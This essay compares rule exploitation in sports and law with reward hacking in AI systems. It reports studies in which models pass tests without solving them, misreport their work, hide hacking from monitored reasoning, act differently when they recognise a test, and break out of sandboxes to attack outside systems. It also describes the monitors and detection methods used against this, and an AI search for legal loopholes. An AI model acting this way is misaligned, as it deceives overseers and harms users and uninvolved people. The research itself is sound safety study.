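A governing body gets better evidence about a new rule if it decides beforehand what would count as success. Otherwise, it can look through many statistics and announce whichever improved. If a rule has no effect and the governing body tests 20 unrelated statistics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. A public register of the chosen measures would prevent this selective reporting. Pedro Ricou recommends such a register and also recommends comparing each league with its own earlier seasons.

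MLB should also work out how much data it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point change in BABIP, for example, it would need roughly four or five times as many balls in play under each rule as Double-A produces in half a season. It could get them by running the trial for longer or at more levels. If it can do neither, it may as well skip the trial and say that it is changing the rule for other reasons.

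Setting up a comparison group takes little extra work if the league plans for one. MLB still tries new rules in the minors, with five sets of changes planned for various levels in 2026, according to FanGraphs' *MLB To Implement Experimental Minor League Rule Changes for 2026* (2026). Where several leagues play at the same level, MLB could draw lots to decide which get a new rule first, so that any differences in weather, parks and players would be due to chance rather than its choice of leagues. The next year, it could extend the rule to the rest and see whether they changed in the same way.

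A governing body should measure a new rule's side effects separately, and it can often guess which ones to look for by asking what else a team could do to get the reward the rule offers. A league that raises the value of a win should count fouls as well as goals, and one that speeds up play should track injuries for several years.

Even a well-designed minor-league trial can miss ways to exploit a new rule. Minor-league clubs exist largely to develop players, so they have less reason than major-league clubs to spend money and effort looking for gaps in a temporary rule. A trial can measure how the rule affects ordinary play, but teams will probably start searching hardest for ways around it only after the top league adopts it.

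## Specification gaming in AI systems

Unlike a sports team, which has to think of an exploit, an AI system in training can come across one by accident. It attempts similar tasks many thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever scores well. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a system games the reward it is trained or scored on.

### How training reinforces a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and a program called a grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task.

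Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at a programming problem, and the grader gives a reward of 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. Six attempts fail, one solves the problem, and one passes only because it contains the expected answers to those tests. The average reward is 0.25, so both passing programs score 0.75 above it, and training reinforces them equally. If the problem is so hard that no attempt solves it, training reinforces only the program with the copied answers.

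*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on easy problems, leading coding models rarely tried to obtain an answer instead of working it out, but that more of them tried this on harder problems.

The best-known early case involved the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how an AI agent steered its boat in circles to collect power-ups and never finished the race. The agent's designers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, so circling was the better strategy if it earned points faster than racing.

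### Models that can describe the intended task

The boat's controller had no general knowledge of racing or of what people wanted from the game. Current language models do have this kind of knowledge, according to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software and research tasks. METR found that OpenAI's o3 model often hacked the grader anyway.

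In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program looked up the answer the grader had already calculated and interfered with the timing, so that it appeared to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intent, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted.

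How often o3 reward hacked depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests that the RE-Bench tasks were easier to hack because the model could see the whole scoring program. The higher rate may also be due to the tasks being harder or to the different supporting software METR used.

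METR also gives the tasks to human experts and pays them more for higher scores. It knew of only one case in which a person had hacked a task in a similar way, though people occasionally cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

METR's tests don't train the model, so o3 gained no reward from these hacks. METR attributes them to a habit o3 learned in training, on tasks that probably resembled the tests.

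Coding agents can run commands and search for information as well as write code, so they have more ways to find an answer. Rogero describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. In June 2026, Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a test made from real software problems. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. At that rate, a model that scored 80% on a test would have worked out only about 30% of the problems itself. It might have solved some of the others without looking them up, but we can't tell how many from the score.

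A month later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data. They were apparently looking for a way to score well on the test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

### The newest measurements

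Faisal reports results that the testing company Gray Swan published on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
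|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The ranking among the best models is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

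A low rate of cheating in tests may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But if the result holds more widely, Fable 5.2 may cheat more in ordinary work than in tests it recognises.

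Hacking rates from different tests aren't comparable. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found rates from 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also gave models chances to take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, but found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. The tests differed in which models they used, how tempting the shortcuts were, and what the researchers counted as a hack.

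More capable models don't consistently cheat more often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five attempted to cheat in some runs, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a good deal. Krakovna and colleagues expected accurate specification to matter more as algorithms improved, and that may still be right, because a capable model can do more damage when it cheats. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

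### Does reward hacking spread?

In November 2025 Anthropic published *From Shortcuts to Sabotage*, a study of whether a model that learns reward hacking also misbehaves in other ways. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack sharply increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation could have thought the problem was solved.

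*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a narrower kind of spread in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model's rate of reward hacking on other tasks rose from 28% to 78% after researchers trained it on examples of hacks that did only minor harm.

Anthropic followed its first study with a larger one in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to see what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

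In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it described the outside system as real before attacking it. The model never made an unauthorised attack before it was trained on hackable tasks, so that training is the likely cause.

But the model behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research. The earlier study had found sabotage, so what else a model learns may depend on how it learns to hack. Many of the usual tests of a model's behaviour have no obvious grader, and Qi and colleagues say it is very hard to tell from such tests that anything is wrong with this model.

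### How developers detect it

Developers can keep some tests hidden from the model. A program with copied answers will pass the visible tests and usually fail the hidden ones. A genuine attempt at a solution may also fail them because of a bug, so somebody still has to find out why a program failed.

*EvilGenie* (2025) compared hidden tests with an automatic check for changes to the test files and with a language model that judged each solution. The language model was very good at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests added little.

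Another approach is to set tasks that a model can't solve honestly. ImpossibleBench, which *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used to measure hacking, changes the tests of ordinary programming problems to contradict the instructions. A model that passes must have ignored the instructions, so nobody needs to judge its intent. The method measures a model's tendency to hack, but it can't be used to identify which solutions to ordinary problems are hacks.

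METR began by reading the transcripts of runs with suspiciously high scores. This doesn't work for tasks on which every success gets the same score, so for those METR had another model flag suspicious runs, then checked them by hand. It tried both methods on one set of runs by an older model. Checking high scores found three hacks and model flagging found four, but two were the same, so the methods found five in all. If the two methods miss hacks independently, the likely total is six (4 × 3 / 2). The true number could be higher, because the same hacks are probably hard for both methods to spot.

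Reading a model's own account of its solution isn't enough to rule out specification gaming. In tests of Fable 5.2, peralice at first thought some flagged runs were grader errors because the model's descriptions sounded honest. But the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference affected what the solution did.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor this text, called the chain of thought. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on a selection of METR's 2,752 past queries to o3. METR then read the 15 highest-scoring examples and 10 random ones, and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified such reasoning.

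AISI's later results are less encouraging. The models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore relies on an automated monitor that reviews actions as well as reasoning, followed by manual review.

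### Repairing the test, the instructions or the reward

The most direct fix is to close the gap in the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in tests from past hacks and turns them into a checklist for test designers. It also introduces BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to look for such flaws automatically. Designers can run it before any model takes the test.

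According to Rogero, sources generally agree that tests that are harder to exploit reduce hacking, but agents sometimes look for another loophole. When the Qwen developers blocked some commands that agents had used to find answers online, the agents tried other commands.

Changing the instructions is much cheaper. METR added different sentences to one task and ran o3 20 times with each version. Rogero reproduces the results:

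| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs out of 20, so none of these sentences clearly helped. *BAITBENCH* had enough data to detect a small effect. Its prompt about producing valid results reduced hacking by 6.2 percentage points, but the overall rate stayed above 50%.

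Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following its instructions, so training shouldn't also teach it to disregard what developers want. The method is meant to keep hacking from leading to worse behaviour, while still showing developers where their graders are weak. Rogero says it worked better than further training on human feedback, but that it has known gaps and nobody fully understands why it works. Anthropic recommends it only alongside other measures.

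Some developers also train models to follow written values. *It's Just a Small Weapon* tested whether such character training protects a model that later trains on hackable tasks. It first gave character training to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and then rewarded it for hacking in coding environments. The character training did not prevent reward hacking on new tasks.

### A penalty that hid the problem

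A developer could instead run a monitor during training and reduce the reward whenever the monitor catches a hack. METR warned against this in 2025. The penalty applies only to hacks the monitor detects, so training also favours hacks it misses. METR thought it safer to use the monitor to find gaps in the grader and fix them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore lose reward for mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it took one.

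To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
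| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model initially made 100 hacks and did not mention 11 of them. A 26% increase would bring the total to 126, with about 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking would have increased overall, but anyone who judged the repair by counting hacking-related terms would have thought it had removed more than half of the problem.

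Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The exact percentages matter less because they come from one small run and the features of a solution are only an indirect sign of hacking. The direction of the result agrees with METR's warning and with a 2025 OpenAI study, cited by Rogero, in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning hid their intentions and continued to hack.

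Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't stop any hacks, but it preserves a way to find them. This method didn't catch every hack, since the model left one in nine out of its reasoning at the start of the run.

### Searching human rules for loopholes

Laws also use measurable conditions as stand-ins for their purposes, so a model that learns to exploit a grader might learn to exploit a law. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* with SocioHack, 72 simulated settings in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They based 32 of them on real regulations with known loopholes, including the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new company that then files for bankruptcy. They removed the amendments that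 had closed these loopholes and checked whether a model would find the loopholes again.

Training works as follows:

1. The model reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes several plans. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model works out which actions each plan involves, simulates the results and scores them.
3. A plan that breaks a rule added during training gets no reward. Any other valid plan gets half a point, or a full point if it beats the best score so far, plus up to one point for its rank within the group.
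4. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it, and the model tries again.

The trained model found 61% of the historical loopholes, and 91% of its strategies matched a known one. Another model labeled the matches, and its labels agreed with those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

Training made less difference than those figures suggest. Liu and colleagues took the same number of plans from the untrained model, and these included 54% of the loopholes. The model may have already known some of them, since news reports and policy documents had described them. The other 40 settings reduce this problem because they contain planted loopholes, half of them in fictional worlds. In the fictional settings, about a third of the model's distinct strategies matched no planted loophole. Some of these may be new loopholes, but others may not work.

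The usual safeguards did little because models tend to refuse openly harmful requests, and these prompts only asked for a high score under a set of rules. When Liu and colleagues had language models amend the rules, the changes often stopped one version of a strategy but left the underlying weakness in place. Each new rule also pushed the search towards subtler loopholes.

Legislators could run the same kind of search on a draft law before passing it. Liu and colleagues found that the model tended to find loopholes in the order authorities had closed them, and that it also found some that pending reforms were meant to close. That order would help drafters decide which gaps to fix first.

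Tax law is an obvious place to test whether AI can find loopholes, because well-advised taxpayers already search for them. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models could check a tax strategy, fill in its missing steps or invent a complete one. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new, and the researchers think tax agencies could use such models to find abuses.

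*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype for policy-makers that translates legal rules into a formal language and searches them for ways to avoid tax. The prototype found a loophole in a complex test case. Translation was the main bottleneck because even large language models did not do it well enough, and a mistranslation could make the system report a false loophole or miss a real one. The prototype doesn't propose new wording because its developers think a human policy-maker should make the final decision.

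A draft rule that passes an AI model's search for loopholes could still have some. In the SocioHack experiment, the trained model missed nearly four in ten of the loopholes that people had already found.

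## What carries over from sport to AI, and what does not

A sports league and an AI developer both write down a measurable version of what they want, and both then get high scores that were achieved in the wrong way. The parts of these two problems correspond fairly well to each other and to the parts of a third problem, regulating AI companies.

| Sport | Training a model | Regulating an AI company |
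|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Developer | Legislature or agency |
| Team | Model | Company |
| Spirit of the game | What the developer wants | Purpose of the law |
| Written rules and points | Reward | Text of the law |
| Inspection and refereeing | Evaluation and monitoring | Enforcement |

Inspection in sport closely matches evaluation in AI. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that stress-test the model's behaviour. Formula One's load test on a parked car resembles the fixed tests, and its on-board cameras resemble the monitoring.

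The analogy between rules and rewards is weaker. A basketball player can read a rule and decide that breaking it is worth the penalty, whereas a model may never have access to its reward.

A reward doesn't distinguish exploits from cheating. AISI calls a shortcut "cheating" if it is outside the scope of the task or against the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. If the grader misses a forbidden shortcut, training reinforces it just as strongly as a permitted one. Sport's experience with exploits is therefore most useful for gaps in a reward. Drug testing might be a better comparison for models that ignore explicit instructions.

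### Measure under the conditions that matter

The FIA began testing engines hot because inspectors could learn too little from a cold engine about its compression ratio on the track. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looked for a similar gap between tests and real use in AI agents. Their tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one might expect if models behaved best when they thought someone was watching.

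The models' guesses about what each test was for may explain the gap. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one changed the results a lot, in opposite directions.

peralice found a gap in the more familiar direction. In a benchmark of planted temptations, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had flaws, and peralice's tentative view is that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the benchmark made it look three times as honest as it was.

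The lesson of testing under real conditions also applies to AI, but it is harder to follow. An inspector who heats an engine to 130°C reproduces one of the conditions on the track, and the metal expands whether the engine is being tested or raced. With a language model, the conditions include how the model interprets its situation, which a developer cannot set directly.

### Look for where a repair moves the incentive

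When the NBA flattened its lottery odds, the strongest incentive to lose shifted from teams at the bottom of the standings to teams around tenth place in their conference. Anyone with the table of odds could have worked this out before the season began.

In SocioHack, a set of simulated legal settings, Liu and colleagues found that incentives repeatedly shifted to new loopholes as new rules closed the ones the model had found. When they extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the settings, the best scores came early, but the model was still finding loopholes at the end, often variants of earlier ones. Multiplying penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones. Because these were simulations, they are evidence about how loophole-seeking works, but not about how much damage it would do.

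Their airline setting gives an example. A flight with a stop sometimes costs less than a direct flight to the place where it stops, so a traveller can buy the longer ticket and get off early. Airlines have responded by requiring checked bags to go to the final destination and using software to detect skipped flights. The trained model's plan got around both by having travellers take only hand luggage and not link their frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings.

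Theory also gives a developer who has closed one gap in a reward reason to assume that there is another. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. They show that there is usually no such proxy.

A league can often calculate where the next gap in its rules will be because a team out of the playoffs has few options beyond winning and losing. A model has far more options, so a developer has to search for gaps by continuing to train on the repaired reward and checking what the model does, even after the old hack has disappeared. After Google's mistaken penalty, for example, the old warning signs faded while the hacking continued.

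### Give someone a reason to report exploits

Formula One teams report their rivals' exploits without being asked, as they did with Mercedes's diffuser, because they lose places while the exploits work.

AI has nobody in quite the same position. A competitor can test the public version of a model but can't watch its training, and a user whose program passed a test the model had hacked may not find out for months. AISI found that asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, and it treats its own counts of cheating as minimums because its automated monitor misses some cases.

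AI developers can invite outsiders to examine their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week trial, agreed in November 2026, in which staff from Transluce, an AI research organisation, will work at OpenAI's offices. They will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, and share their findings with the company and the public. This is closer access than a Formula One team gets to a rival's factory, but it depends on OpenAI's agreement and lasts for a fixed time. A Formula One team can scrutinise its rivals without an invitation and has a reason to do so all season.

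Outsiders can also find problems in what developers publish. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. When Anthropic analysed the model's internal workings during its audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the good results. The complaint is useful, but a developer doesn't have to respond to a blog post the way Formula One stewards have to rule on a protest.

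This lesson is the hardest of the four to apply to AI. A cash reward would give people a reason to report exploits, but most of the evidence is in training records that only the developer's staff can see.

### Try the repair on a small scale

MLB's minor-league trial of the pitch clock predicted its effect in the majors well. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried something similar at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took anonymised conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader counted the replies that showed various kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they repeated the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

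Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a forecast of no change on 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour but was no better on average, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

The worst error concerned calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. Without such a copy, their method shares a weakness with minor-league trials, which may predict ordinary play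 well and still miss an exploit.

Even so, this lesson carries over better than the other three. A baseball league can't replay the same game under different rules, but a developer can give the same conversation to two models, one trained with a repair and one without. Any difference between their responses beyond random variation must come from the repair.

### Can a shared spirit do what rules cannot?

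All four lessons assume that the rule-maker has to keep repairing its rules. *Optimized for Something other than Winning*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that cricket avoids some of that work by also expecting players to respect the "spirit of cricket", which the preamble to the sport's laws mentions but does not define precisely. In a match against Australia, England's Jonny Bairstow stepped forward after a ball because he thought play had stopped, and Australia's wicketkeeper, Alex Carey, threw the ball at the stumps and got him out. Everyone agreed that this was legal, but the two captains disagreed about whether it was within the spirit of cricket. Players sometimes give up a large advantage for this spirit. India's MS Dhoni once withdrew an appeal that had legally got England's Ian Bell out, and let him go on batting.

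The essay contrasts this with football, where players fall over dramatically to win free kicks. One team gains by doing it, but when every team does it, the advantage cancels out and the game is worse. In cricket, a new tactic starts an argument about whether everyone should be allowed to use it. Players accepted the switch hit, in which a batter changes from right-handed to left-handed as the ball arrives, but the underarm ball led to a ban. The essay argues that the spirit of cricket resists Goodhart's law because it is unwritten, so players have no text to search for gaps.

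Restraint can be exploited, as the essay's author acknowledges in the comments. A bowler may run out a batter who sets off before the ball is bowled, but by custom he warns the batter first. If a team knew that its opponents would never run anyone out this way, its batters could set off early every time.

Several commenters doubted that vagueness offers much protection against exploitation. One argued that a foul is whatever the referee says it is, and the spirit of cricket is whatever cricket lovers say it is, so a strong optimiser would start to predict the judges. Another defended the essay, arguing that a person who judges an act afterwards by unwritten standards is much harder to exploit than rules published in advance. A third replied that players must somehow learn what game they are meant to play, and that this would also teach them enough about the judges to exploit them. The author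 concluded that cricket resists Goodhart's law but does not defeat it, since a superintelligent player could in principle brainwash everyone into approving of its tactics.

Evidence from AI training supports the critics. In March 2026 Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen. During one stretch of training for the o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though that training included no such tests. Its reasoning also covered whether hidden tests would catch a workaround and whether a monitor could see it running code. Such reasoning accompanied both good and bad behaviour, so it is better evidence that models learn to predict how they will be judged than that they can control the outcome.

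The spirit of cricket works because players care what other cricketers think of them, and because they would have to play the worse game that exploiting the rules produces. Training a model on judges' approval rewards it for getting that approval by any means. A developer also gains little by leaving the spirit unwritten, because it has to convey its standards to the model somehow. Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, include behaving consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Checking whether Claude does this would require the measurement that cheema says is missing.

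### Where athletes and models differ

Much of what limits exploits in sport comes from the athletes' situation. They play on camera, grew up with the game's norms, and lose their living if people stop watching. A model has no living to lose, and most of its work gets little scrutiny. Calculator hacking occurred at a rate of 35 cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so someone who read 300 replies would have had about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any.

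Harm in sport also usually falls on people who chose to compete, whether it is as minor as the singles batters lost to the infield shift or as serious as the deaths in the 1979 Fastnet Race. By contrast, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, then restricted internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its testing.

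A new rule changes athletes' incentives but not the athletes themselves. An NBA defender who has stopped committing take fouls still knows how to, and would probably start again if the league dropped the penalty. Training, however, changes the AI model itself. This could be an advantage, because a developer might remove a bad tendency altogether, which no league can do to a player.

A developer may not be able to tell whether a tendency is gone or hidden. Sport has no real equivalent of this problem, because leagues don't rebuild the players they catch exploiting a rule. In one test OpenAI's researchers studied, o3 was under pressure to falsify a log. Falsification fell from 95.2% of runs at a late stage of the model's early training to 0.7% at release, and written metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether the model had come to behave well for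 good reasons or had just stopped writing its metagaming down. They warn that training directly against such reasoning could make a model better at avoiding detection.

Models also change faster than any sport's rules. The conversations that Williams and colleagues studied came from four OpenAI models deployed between August 2025 and March 2026, while a change to football's laws takes nine months from the proposal deadline to take effect. A developer can at least change a reward without a vote. But a model works in far more settings than a team does, and a fix in one may not work in another. Anthropic's further training, for example, removed misbehaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks.

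A league is also free to decide what its game is for. MLB could restrict the shift because it preferred the look of the old infield, and people outside baseball had no standing to object. An AI developer doesn't have that freedom. If it decided that passing the visible tests was good enough, its customers would still have programs that didn't work, and its agents could still harm people who had never agreed to take part.

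### Rules for companies

Someone who accepts these limits could still argue that sports teams are better compared to AI companies. A company reads the law much as a team reads the rulebook, and may pay lawyers to look for gaps. It has rivals with a reason to complain, cares about its reputation, and usually takes months to change course.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, supports this reply with examples from the history of technology law. It borrows a distinction from AI research between what a designer wants, what the designer specifies, and what the system does. In law, these correspond to a rule's purpose, its text, and the rule as courts and officials apply it. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

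A proxy can cover too much or too little. A park's ban on vehicles needlessly excludes electric cars if the aim is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, and it misses portable speakers if the aim is to stop loud music. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty covered too little. It prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, but the Soviet Union developed a missile that came down before completing a circuit, so it never counted as being in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban such missiles in 1979, a long delay even compared with rule changes in sport.

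A proxy can also work at first and later go out of date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many operations they could perform per second. It raised the threshold from 195 million in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000 as ordinary computers improved. By then, buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept this kind of limit until 2006.

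The same could happen to rules that single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. As computing gets cheaper, more models that pose little danger will exceed such a threshold, and as training methods improve, more models that are dangerous will stay below it. The cost of training a system to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

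The paper's example of AI chips looks most like Formula One. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its leading chips to fall within the limits and sold the new versions there. A year later the Commerce Department restricted those too, with a rule that took effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the new limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

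The paper recommends avoiding proxies where a law can work without them, stating the law's purpose in its text, reviewing rules regularly and making them quick to update. MLB similarly attached a statement of purpose to its shift limits. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Sport provides better evidence for quick updates, since college football closed the extra-defender loophole in four days. But quick updates also give companies that followed the old rule in good faith less time to adapt.

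Sport is a better guide to regulating companies than to training models, though a government has less control over a company than a league has over a team. Teams agree to join a league and have to accept its rulings to keep playing, while a company can challenge a regulation in court or move some of its work abroad.

Regulators will also need tests of the models themselves. A law can require a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it, but the model may behave differently in the test than in real use. The result could then be wrong even if the company follows the law honestly and the regulator does its job well.
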